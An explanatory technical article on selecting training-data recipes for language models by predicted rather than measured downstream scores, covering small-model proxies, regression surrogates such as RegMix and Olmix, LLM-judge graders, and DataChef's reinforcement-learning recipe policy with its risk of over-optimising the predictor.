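# Choosing training data by a predicted score, and the risk of over-optimising the predictor

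## What is a data recipe, and why is its score predicted instead of measured?

A large language model's abilities depend heavily on the text its developers choose to train it on. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses enormous general collections of text. Later stages use much smaller sets of examples to prepare the model for particular work. The most common of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model questions paired with good answers and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that it becomes more likely to give such answers. Developers usually make these examples from public datasets that differ in format and quality, so they must decide which sources to use, what to discard, what to rewrite and how much of each source to include.

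A *data recipe* is that series of decisions written as a runnable pipeline, together with the training dataset it produces. *DataChef* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair, $r = (g, d)$, where $g$ is the pipeline, in this case a Python script, and $d = g(\mathcal{D})$ is the dataset the script produces from the raw sources $\mathcal{D}$. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also includes training settings, such as the learning rate, in the recipe. Below, the term excludes training settings.

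### One recipe from start to finish

ClimaQA is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) about climate science. Chen and colleagues print a recipe that their system wrote for it. In outline:

1. The script loads two public datasets: open-ended questions and answers about earth science from the Stack Exchange forums, and ScienceQA, a collection of science questions that already come with answer options.
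2. A language model rewrites each forum exchange as a four-option multiple-choice question, with wrong options that sound plausible.
3. A keyword filter keeps only those ScienceQA questions whose category or topic mentions climate, weather, atmosphere, ocean or environment.
4. The script merges the two sets, removes duplicate questions and saves the rest in a standard chat format.
5. If more than 10,000 examples remain, the experimenters keep a random 10,000.

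The experimenters then fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, for three passes over the data and measure its accuracy on ClimaQA's questions. That accuracy is the recipe's *downstream score*, which is the benchmark result of a model actually trained on the recipe's dataset.

The choice of data makes a large difference. The same model scored 15.1 on ClimaQA before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues cleaned the available sources by hand and trained the model on one source at a time. The resulting models averaged 26.0, and the best one scored 43.6.

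Such a comparison can isolate the effect of the data only if everything after the pipeline stays the same. *DataFlow-Harness* (2026), which tests pipelines built by coding agents, fixes the number of examples, the base model, the training settings and the test, so the pipeline is the main remaining source of differences. Some noise remains, and the benchmark can also be coarse. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that many of these experiments use, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3.3 points.

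It is hard to judge a recipe by reading it. For instance, the ClimaQA script puts the answers to the rewritten forum questions in lower case but gives the ScienceQA answers as capital letters. This may do no harm, or it may lower the score by a point or two. To find out, someone would have to train the model both ways and compare the scores.

### The objective and its substitute

Write $M_d$ for the base model after fine-tuning on dataset $d$, and $\tau(M)$ for the benchmark score of a model $M$. The thing one wants is the recipe

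$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(M_{d})\big], \qquad r = (g, d).$$

The goal is to choose, among all recipes that run, the one whose dataset produces the model with the highest expected score. The score is an expected one because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples and in which 10,000 are kept under the cap. Liu and colleagues state nearly the same goal. They maximise the score, averaged across several subject areas, over all permitted recipes. Chen and colleagues train a model to write recipes, so they maximise the average score of the recipes it writes.

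Each evaluation of $\tau(M_d)$ takes a training run and a test. A *predictor* is any cheap method that estimates the downstream score of a recipe without the full training run. Call its output $p(r)$. The substitute problem is

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_{r}\; p(r).$$

When an optimiser maximises $p(r)$, that quantity is also called the *proxy reward*. Some predictors are regressions fitted to the results of many small training runs. Others, including the one Chen and colleagues use, are language models that grade a sample of the dataset against a rubric. Either way, the second formula no longer contains $\tau$. The two problems have the same answer only to the extent that $p$ is high where the downstream score is high.

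### What measuring would cost

The settings published by Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much computing time is saved by predicting scores. Their system trains on about 5,000 tasks, each consisting of a benchmark and a set of available sources. It writes 8 candidate recipes per task, for a total of 40,000. Each training step handles 128 candidates and takes 20.2 minutes on average, so the run needs about 313 steps, or 105 hours, on 10 Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs. That is roughly 1,050 GPU-hours, or a little over a minute and a half of GPU time per candidate. This total includes writing, executing and grading the recipes, and updating the model. Grading takes less than 2 of the 20.2 minutes in each step.

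Liu and colleagues' system trained and tested 16 recipes on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in one 20-hour experiment on a single GPU, and 17 in another, which works out to about 1.2 GPU-hours per recipe. At that rate, fine-tuning and testing a model for each of the 40,000 candidates would take 48,000 GPU-hours, or 200 days on the same 10 GPUs instead of four and a half.

The assumption could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the 1.2 hours include time spent looking for datasets and generating new examples, and because each model was tested on six benchmarks instead of one. It could be too low because Liu and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small number of added weights, and because they tested on only part of each benchmark during the search. For comparison, *On-Demand Attention* (2026) reports about 109 GPU-hours, on older A100 chips,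 to train Qwen3-1.7B on 1.66 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If an example averages 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, then three passes over 10,000 examples make 30 million tokens, which would take about 2 GPU-hours at the same rate, before any testing. That run used much longer texts and a modified architecture, so it can only confirm the order of magnitude. An hour or two per recipe seems about right.

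The computation for a training run grows quickly with model size. A standard rule of thumb, which Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) use for their own estimates in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, puts it at $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times as much computation. One full pretraining run may be the largest expense of the project, so testing many data mixtures at full scale is infeasible. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason the field instead fits surrogates that need little computation.

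Some researchers do measure recipes' scores. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares ways of making training data for coding agents by generating 10,000 examples with each and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model every time. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an automated search in which every observation requires running the recipe, fine-tuning a model and testing it. Liu and colleagues do the same, but also use a predictor to decide which candidate to train next, and the measured scores keep correcting it. This limits how many recipes they can try: their four experiments with six benchmarks covered between 8 and 17 each. Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning uses 128 candidates per step, and needs all their rewards before the next step can begin. At 1.2 GPU-hours per candidate, each step would involve a 15-hour wait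 for rewards.

### Four ideas from machine learning

**Reinforcement learning** trains a *policy* by scoring the actions it tries. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. Here the situation is a description of a task and its sources, the action is an entire recipe, and the policy is a language model, called the *recipe policy*. The policy produces several recipes, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring recipes more probable and the others less probable. After many rounds, most of the policy's recipes resemble those that scored well earlier. The algorithm has no information about quality except the score, so it reinforces a recipe that scores well for a bad reason as much as one that scores well for a good reason.

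**KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the *nat*. Suppose that a policy at first rewrites its sources with a language model in half of its recipes, and after training in 90% of them. Looking only at that choice, the divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats. If nothing had changed it would be zero. The order matters: swap $P$ and $Q$ and the result is 0.51. Researchers use KL divergence to record how far training has carried a policy from its starting point, and also as a brake. Chen and colleagues, for example, include in their training objective a penalty proportional to the divergence from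 a fixed reference policy.

**Pearson correlation** describes how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. With predicted scores $x_i$ and downstream scores $y_i$ for the same recipes, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. The value runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its square gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for. Chen and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.59 between their grader's scores and downstream scores, and a correlation of that size corresponds to about 35% of the variation. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a predictor that overrates every recipe by 20 points can still reach 1. It also belongs to the particular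 recipes that went into the calculation. A predictor that separates terrible datasets from decent ones will show a healthy correlation on a varied collection, and may still be useless for ranking the best few.

Developers fit a model on **training data**, use **validation data** to choose between versions of it, and save **held-out data** for a final test. The version with the best validation score tends to have been partly lucky, so its score is a bit too high, and only fresh data can correct it. Liu and colleagues, however, picked their final models using part of each benchmark and then reported scores on the whole benchmark, including the questions used to pick the models. With so few candidates, luck had little chance to raise the scores, and the final scores came within a point of the earlier ones.

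In recipe search, training and test data must be kept separate at two levels. The examples in a recipe's dataset train the small model, so they must not contain the benchmark's own questions. The tasks train the recipe policy, so a fair test of the policy needs whole benchmarks it did not train on. Chen and colleagues collected 31 benchmarks, trained on tasks made from 25 and held out 6. Three of the six come from fields that the training tasks also cover, such as mathematics, and three from new fields, such as finance.

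### Two questions about a trained recipe policy

*Policy transfer* means that a trained recipe policy still produces recipes with a high proxy reward on a held-out task. Checking this takes little compute, because the predictor scores the recipes and nobody has to train a model on the data.

*Predictor validity* is the separate question of whether a high proxy reward still means a high downstream score, especially on the recipes that this policy writes. Testing this requires training models on those recipes and running the benchmark; more scoring with the predictor cannot replace that. The correlation of 0.59 does not establish validity on the policy's recipes either, because Chen and colleagues calculated it on samples of the available sources and subsets chosen by answer length, none of which the policy had written.

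A recipe's grader score and its downstream score can disagree. On PHYSICS, a held-out benchmark of university-level problems, the grader gave the trained policy's recipes an average of 61.4 out of 100, against 19.7 for recipes by Kimi-K2, a general-purpose model with no such training. The downstream scores were 8.7 and 9.0 respectively. This is a weak comparison, because the grader's figures average 32 recipes and count the failed ones as zero, whereas each downstream score comes from a single working recipe picked at random. Still, from the grader's scores alone, one would expect the trained policy to win clearly on the benchmark, and it did not. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that a good result obtained with a proxy in data selection is evidence about the proxy, the policy and the training procedure together, and does not establish that the proxy matches the real objective.

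A search for recipes with high predicted scores will also choose recipes that the predictor overrates. If the search goes far enough, the predicted score can keep rising while the models trained on the data get worse, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

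## How are predictors of downstream performance built, and how accurate are they?

There are four main ways to predict a recipe's downstream score without the full training run: test the data on a small model, estimate from a model's gradients how much each example would help, ask a language model to grade the data, or fit a function to the results of many small training runs. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from pretraining, where a recipe is often just a *mixture*, meaning the share of training tokens that comes from each source, or *domain*, such as web text, code or books.

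Many of these predictors predict a *loss* instead of a benchmark score. A model's loss on a piece of text is lower when the model gives that text a higher probability, so lower is better. *Validation loss* is the loss on text the model did not train on. Small models get many benchmark questions wrong whatever data they train on, but their loss still changes with the data. Using loss also assumes that a recipe with a lower loss will have a higher downstream score.

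### Testing recipes on a small model

The simplest predictor is a smaller version of the real experiment. Developers train the same small model on each candidate dataset and assume that the best dataset for the small model is also the best for the large one.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can be used to choose the pretraining corpus for a larger one. They compared 25 corpora, including well-known web collections and variants of them with different filtering, deduplication and mixing. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds (a seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data), for a total of 1,050 models. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether results from the small models identified the corpus that gave the better 1-billion-parameter model,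 judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from 150-million-parameter models were correct about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these small runs takes only about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, because smaller models are also trained on fewer tokens.

That is good enough to rule out bad corpora, but it gives less confidence when choosing among the best few, because mistakes are most likely when two corpora are nearly equal. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs with different seeds was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy even at the largest size, so a small advantage can be due to chance.

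Accuracy also depends heavily on the benchmark. Magnusson and colleagues could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the large runs needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, almost no prediction made with less compute than the large runs beat guessing. Recording the probability that the small model gives to the correct answer, instead of whether it answers correctly, often improved predictions. This raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from near chance to about 80% on two coding benchmarks, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

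Magnusson and colleagues also tried training at several sizes, fitting a curve (a *scaling law*) and extrapolating it to the large size. None of their eight versions of this method made better decisions than ranking corpora at a single size with the same compute. The curves did cross often, and extrapolation could in principle reveal a corpus that starts behind and overtakes later.

### How training settings can reverse a ranking

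*DataDecide* uses the same training settings for every corpus at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because developers who adopt a dataset will then tune the settings to suit it. The dataset they want is

$$D_{i^*} = \arg\min_i \; \min_{\lambda}\; \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(D_i; \lambda)\big),$$

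where $\theta(D_i;\lambda)$ is the model trained on dataset $D_i$ with settings $\lambda$, and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is its validation loss. In words, each dataset competes at its own best settings.

The setting with the most effect on the ranking was the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used web corpus, and separately on a variant with stricter removal of repeated text, using two similar and typical learning rates. DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark results at the lower rate, but the variant was better on both at the slightly higher rate.

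A single training step shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the validation loss, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $H$ the matrix that describes the curvature of the validation loss. The step changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

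The first term is the reduction in loss from moving in a useful direction, and the second is the increase from overshooting. Suppose the change in loss is $-\eta + 4\eta^2$ for dataset A and $-0.8\eta + \eta^2$ for dataset B. At a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, A looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.0096, compared with 0.0079 for B. At 0.1, B looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.07, compared with 0.06 for A.

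The proposed remedy is to train the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This makes the small models worse, but only their order matters, and at a tiny learning rate the first term decides that order. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 recipes, with large models tuned separately for each recipe. They compared the small-model and large-model rankings by *Spearman correlation*, which is the Pearson correlation between two rankings instead of two sets of scores. The correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, and rose above 0.92 for all three small architectures at learning rates below 0.0001. A team that used standard rates and took only its few top-ranked recipes to full scale could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

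Those improvements are large, and the experiment was thorough, with over 20,000 training runs. But it covered only pretraining with a single pass over the data and target models of up to a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues leave repeated passes to future work, while fine-tuning recipes such as DataChef's use three. They also explain that at tiny learning rates the ranking depends mostly on how closely the training data resembles the validation data, so the method works well only if the validation data is well chosen.

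### Estimating the influence of each example

The first term of the formula above also gives a way to score individual examples. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on one training example $z$, and let $g_{\text{val}}$ now be the gradient on a target set, for instance questions like those in the benchmark. A small training step on $z$ changes the target loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_z .$$

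An *influence estimate* compares the gradient of a model's loss on a training example with the gradient of its loss on a target set. Learning from the example should lower the loss on the target set if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raise it if they point in opposite directions. Developers calculate the estimate from a model and a target set, without fitting it to downstream scores.

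The estimate is only valid for a small step from the current weights, whereas a full training run takes thousands of steps and moves the weights a long way. Scoring a whole dataset by adding up the estimates for its examples also ignores how the examples affect each other. A thousand copies of one helpful example would get a thousand times its estimated benefit, even though most of the actual benefit would come from the first few.

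There is evidence that such interactions matter at the level of whole domains. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) analysed 512 existing small training runs on mixtures of 17 domains, with validation loss on web text as the target. Scientific papers, court documents and code looked unfavourable when each domain's effect was added up separately, but combined with web text they lowered the loss by more than the sum predicted.

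### Asking a language model to grade the data

A *judge-based predictor* is a language model that grades a dataset against a rubric, as DataChef's grader does. Developers usually do not fit these predictors to downstream scores, relying instead on the rubric and the model's existing knowledge of good training data.

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), describes two related ways to choose a pretraining mixture by weighing each domain's usefulness against risk, as an investor would with shares. UtiliMax estimates usefulness from a series of training experiments. MEDU (Model Estimated Data Utility) replaces those experiments with assessments by an existing language model, which takes much less compute.

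Apart from its low cost, the main advantage of a judge is that it can grade almost anything. A regression that takes only mixture weights as input cannot score a recipe that rewrites forum posts as multiple-choice questions, but a judge can read the resulting questions and grade them. Judges therefore suit systems such as DataChef, whose recipes are whole programs.

The disadvantage of a judge is that it gives no measure of its own error. Someone who fits a regression to training results can see how badly it fits them, but a judge's grade of 80 out of 100 has no known relation to a benchmark score until someone trains models on graded datasets and compares their benchmark scores with the grades. DataChef's developers did this and found a correlation of 0.59.

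### Fitting a function to many small runs

*Surrogate regression* learns the relation between recipe and result from examples. For mixtures, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample a few dozen to a few hundred different mixtures at random.
2. Train a small model on each one and measure its loss on the target tasks.
3. Fit a function that takes the mixture weights and returns the loss.
4. Find the mixture for which the fitted function gives the lowest loss.
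5. Train the large model on that mixture.

One common choice for step 3 is the log-linear form,

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp\big(A_i^{\top} p\big),$$

where $p$ is the list of mixture weights, $c_i$ is a floor that the loss on task $i$ cannot go below, and $A_i$ contains one coefficient per domain. The lower a domain's coefficient, the more it helps with the task.

Here is an invented example with three domains and two tasks. Four small runs give these losses:

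| Run | Web | Code | Books | General questions | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.93 | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| C | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| D | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.32 | 0.85 | 1.08 |

Each task has four unknowns (the floor and three coefficients), so four runs without noise are just enough. With $w$, $k$ and $b$ for the shares of web text, code and books, the fit is

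$$\hat f_{\text{questions}} = 0.5 + e^{-1.0w + 0.2k - 0.6b}, \qquad \hat f_{\text{programming}} = 0.4 + e^{0.3w - 1.6k + 0.5b}.$$

The average of the two functions is lowest at 43% web text, 57% code and no books, where it predicts a loss of 1.04. The mix has no books because web text has a lower coefficient than books for both tasks.

Using two functions matters because a single log-linear function always has its minimum at 100% of one domain. The weighted average in its exponent is lowest when all the weight goes to the smallest coefficient. If a single function were fitted to the last column of the table, its minimum would be at pure code. The two separate functions give pure code a loss of 1.16, which is worse than runs B and D.

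### RegMix and its 512 small runs

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made this procedure popular with *RegMix*. They trained 512 models, each with about 1 million parameters, on random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile, a public collection of text. Together, these runs took about 2% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run. They chose the validation loss on the Pile's web text as the target because, among larger models, it tracked benchmark results better than the loss on any other domain, including Wikipedia.

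On 64 new mixtures, each used to train a 1-billion-parameter model, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.88 for linear regression and 0.97 for LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Training many small models briefly also worked better than training a few for longer: 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave a better predictor than 128 models on 0.8 billion each.

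A correlation of 0.97 from such tiny models is impressive, but 64 mixtures is a small test. Mao and Du repeated the analysis and got 0.96 for LightGBM, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 0.98. They also tried a simpler model that contains one term for each domain and one for each pair of domains:

$$\hat y = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j .$$

It reached 0.975, and the overlapping intervals make the two methods indistinguishable at that size.

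In their analysis, LightGBM ordered about 93% of the pairs of mixtures correctly, compared with the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues found for their corpora. The two figures are compatible because they come from different kinds of comparison. LightGBM ranked random mixtures by their loss on one kind of text, and many pairs were easy to tell apart because a domain could make up anything from 0% to 100% of the tokens. Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora that people had already tried to make good, and they used benchmark accuracy. A search has to make this second kind of comparison once it has discarded the obviously bad recipes.

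### Olmix: which regression works best?

By 2026 this method had many variants, each with its own regression model and its own evidence of a good fit. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared the variants in *Olmix* while developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models. In their main experiments, they divided a web corpus into 24 topics and trained 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures of the topics. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each proposed mixture. The target was the average loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks, in bits per byte of answer text.

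Chen, Murray and colleagues first checked how small the models could be. Rankings from models with at least 15 million parameters correlated at about 0.89 or higher with rankings from 1-billion-parameter models. At 1 million parameters, the correlation was 0.73. This seems to contradict RegMix, but they report that RegMix's public code builds models closer to 15 million parameters than to 1 million.

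The number of runs required grew in proportion to the number of domains, whereas earlier work had assumed it grew with the square of that number. The recommended minimum is $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ domains, which is 75 for 24 topics and 12 for the invented example above.

The comparison of regression families included LightGBM, Gaussian processes (a method that also returns an uncertainty for each prediction), two kinds of power law and the log-linear form. The baseline was the best mixture among the small runs. Which family fitted best depended on the number of runs, which probably explains why earlier papers disagreed about the best family. One of the power laws was best with 25 runs. The log-linear form was ahead from 75 runs on, and reached a correlation of 0.80 with 118. LightGBM would have needed more than 118 runs for a good fit, which is consistent with RegMix's use of 512. When the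 researchers fitted each family to 128 runs and trained a large model on the mixture it proposed, the log-linear mixture again gave the best result.

Two further experiments allow a direct comparison of how well a regression fits and how good its proposed mixture turns out to be:

| Variation | Setting | Correlation on held-out mixtures | Measured loss of the proposed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the sampled mixtures | Natural proportions | 0.748 | 0.765 |
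| | A strong guess | 0.835 | 0.763 |
| | A weak guess | 0.661 | 0.797 |
| What each function predicts | One task | 0.983 | 0.765 |
| | One family of tasks | 0.958 | 0.777 |
| | The average of all tasks | 0.866 | 0.774 |

(The first and fourth rows seem to describe the same default method but have different correlations, so it is only safe to compare correlations within each half of the table.)

Separate functions for each task gave both the best fit and the best mixture, even though individual tasks are noisier than their average. This agrees with the invented example, where a single function loses the information that different tasks need different data. Otherwise, fit and results were only loosely related. In the first half of the table, an increase in correlation from 0.748 to 0.835 improved the measured loss by only 0.002. In the second half, functions for families of tasks fitted much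 better than one function for the average, yet their mixture did slightly worse. Chen, Murray and colleagues attribute this to noise in going from small to large models, because results from the small models did rank in the same order as the fit.

The method produces better mixtures than using no method. In a longer experiment, the set of domains changed five times and ended at 64. Repeating the whole procedure after each change took 832 small runs and improved the loss by 12.2% compared with mixing the domains in proportion to their size. A version that kept the old ratios among unchanged domains took 216 runs and improved the loss by 11.6%.

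### Using models that already exist

A predictor can also be built without small training runs. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, fitted theirs to 52 open models whose developers had published the training mixtures. They started from an ordinary scaling law, in which the loss falls as parameters and training tokens increase, and let tokens from each domain reduce the loss at a different rate on each benchmark. On models left out of the fit, their formula explained a median of about 91% of the variation across 11 benchmarks. The largest gains over the ordinary law were in coding. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the figure rose from 41% to 92%.

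This takes little compute, but the 52 mixtures were not chosen to be informative. Thirty of the models come from *DataDecide*, and Hamidieh and colleagues warn that the mixtures vary in only a few directions. They treat the estimated effects as associations, not as proof that adding a domain would cause the improvement.

### Accuracy at the recipe the search picks

All the accuracy figures so far come from recipes that people chose beforehand or sampled at random. A search instead returns the recipe with the best prediction, and that recipe tends to lie at the edge of the sample or outside it. In the invented example, every run contained at least 10% books, but the proposed mixture contained none. Suppose the loss on general questions jumps by 0.10 when the share of books falls below 5%, which the four runs could not have revealed. The proposed mixture would then have an average loss of 1.09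 instead of the predicted 1.04, making it worse than run D.

In one *Olmix* experiment, the search left the sampled region. High-quality domains are often small, so a mixture that favours them has to repeat their text. Chen, Murray and colleagues sampled only mixtures that would repeat no domain more than four times, then searched without that limit. The proposed mixture repeated one domain five times, and its measured loss was 0.775. Sampling freely and applying the limit during the search gave a lower loss of 0.765. Applying the limit to both the sample and the search gave the highest loss, 0.786, probably because the small runs then covered too little of the space.

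Mao and Du suggest choosing the small runs deliberately, whereas RegMix sampled them at random and so gave many domains small shares in each run. To predict well across the whole space with their type of model, the best runs are mostly at the extremes, with all the data from one domain or half from each of two. In a simulation, this design matched the original 512 runs with about a quarter fewer runs. But Mao and Du trained no new models. They simulated the results using a function they had fitted to RegMix's data, so the simulation would not include any sharp change in the real loss near the extremes.

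The studies by Magnusson and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues compared existing recipes without optimising anything, so they did not test a predictor at its own optimum. Hamidieh and colleagues trained models on the mixtures that their formula rated best and worst, and the models ranked in the predicted order. This is a useful check, but the best and worst mixtures are the easiest to tell apart.

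Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the mixture RegMix proposed, and it had a lower validation loss than all 64 models trained on random mixtures. Averaging their published benchmark scores over the 13 tasks common to both comparisons gives 49.0 for the proposed mixture, 47.9 for the best random one and 48.4 for web text alone. So the search found a very good mixture, but simply training on web text would have captured a little under half of its benchmark advantage over the best random one. RegMix also averages the 100 mixtures with the best predictions from a large random pool, instead of taking the single best, which gives it some protection against extreme proposals.

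The clearest evidence of a problem comes from *Olmix*, which compared several ways of carrying out step 4. An exact solver found the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Other versions added a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the natural proportions, so their mixtures had higher predicted loss. But when 1-billion-parameter models were trained on the results, the mixture with the larger of the two penalties had the lowest measured loss. This happened even though there were only 24 weights to choose and the function was simple enough to minimise exactly. The size of the error is hard to state, since the predictions were for models with 30 million parameters and the measurements were at 1 billion. Chen, Murray and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noise in the fit and in the transfer between model sizes.

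## How does reinforcement learning use a predictor to write data recipes?

*Olmix* searched over 24 mixture weights with an explicit formula, and the mixture with the best predicted score still wasn't the best one. A language model that writes recipes has far more freedom, because its scripts can select, filter, rewrite or invent data in any way Python allows. To build DataChef, Chen and colleagues trained such a model by reinforcement learning, using a judge-based predictor as the reward.

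### The tasks and the warm-up

In each task, the recipe policy receives a description of a benchmark and a few sample rows from each available dataset. Chen and colleagues chose 31 benchmarks from 19 fields, including mathematics, medicine, agriculture and writing. For each benchmark, a language model suggested search terms, and the team kept the four most popular datasets found with each term, after checking that none overlapped with the benchmark. This produced 257 sources, with 8 to 15 for each task.

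The 25 benchmarks reserved for training would make only 25 tasks. To get about 5,000, the team repeatedly picked one of these benchmarks and paired it with a random subset of its sources. Each benchmark appears about 200 times on average, with different data. The other six benchmarks are the held-out tasks. Three of them, PHYSICS, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench (programming problems), come from fields that the training tasks cover. The other three, ClimaQA, OpenFinData (finance) and CHID (choosing the right Chinese idiom for a gap in a text), come from fields that the training tasks do not cover.

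The policy starts as Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It cannot be trained with reinforcement learning straight away because most of its scripts fail. If all the recipes for a task crash, they receive the same penalty, and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another. Chen and colleagues therefore first used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 worked examples. One large model, Qwen3-Next-80B, wrote a plan for each recipe in ordinary language, and another, Kimi-K2, turned the plan into Python. The team kept only the recipes that ran and produced good data. After fine-tuning, the policy writes both the plan and the code itself.

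### How the verifier turns a dataset into a reward

The judge, which Chen and colleagues call the Data Verifier, is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It receives the task description and one question-and-answer pair at a time, and works through four checks in order:

1. Is the example complete, and free of refusals and endless repetition? If not, it scores 0.
2. Does the answer follow any format that the question asks for? If not, it scores 0.
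3. Is the answer correct? The verifier writes its own short answer and compares the two. If they differ, the example scores 0.
4. Would the example help to train a model for this task? If not, it scores 0.4.

An example that passes all four scores 1.0. The recipe's reward is the average over a sample $\hat d$ of its dataset, unless the script fails:

$$
\mathcal{R}(r) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_{\emptyset} & \text{if the script produces no data,} \\ -\lambda_{\text{fmt}} & \text{if the data is not in the required training format,} \\ \bar{s}(\hat d) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
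$$

Both penalties $\lambda$ are positive, so a script that crashes scores worse than one that produces useless data.

This reward misses much of what makes a dataset useful. Since the verifier grades each example separately, it cannot penalise a dataset for repeating one easy question in a thousand wordings, or for covering only one topic out of ten. The reward also discourages hard questions, because if the verifier gets a question wrong, it will give 0 to an example with the right answer. A dataset of hard, relevant questions on which the verifier accepts a third of the answers scores 0.33, less than the 0.4 for a dataset of correct answers to irrelevant questions.

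The grades are also noisy. During training, each recipe has a budget of 100 examples. If 60% of a recipe's examples pass and the rest score 0, the standard error of the reward is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} \approx 0.05$, or 5 points out of 100. At a 90% pass rate it is 3 points.

### One update, step by step

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Many reinforcement learning methods train a second model to estimate how much reward to expect in each situation. GRPO instead has the policy make several attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. DataChef's policy writes $G = 8$ recipes for each task, and each recipe gets an *advantage*,

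$$
A_i = \frac{\mathcal{R}(r_i) - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},
$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights $\phi$ to increase

$$
\mathcal{J}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(w_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(w_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].
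$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability of recipe $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it.

Suppose that the penalty for a crash is 0.6 and that the eight recipes for one task turn out as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Recipe | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% of examples pass, the rest score 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | The same, from different sources | 0.9 | 1.0 |
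| 3 | 80% pass | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 70% pass | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Every example is correct but off-task | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 10% pass | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 7 | None pass | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 8 | The script crashes | −0.6 | −2.0 |

The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The update makes recipes 1 to 4 more probable and recipes 6 to 8 less probable, with the largest push against the crash. Clipping limits each change. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, the objective gives no extra reward for raising the probability of recipe 1 by more than 20% or lowering that of recipe 8 by more than 20%.

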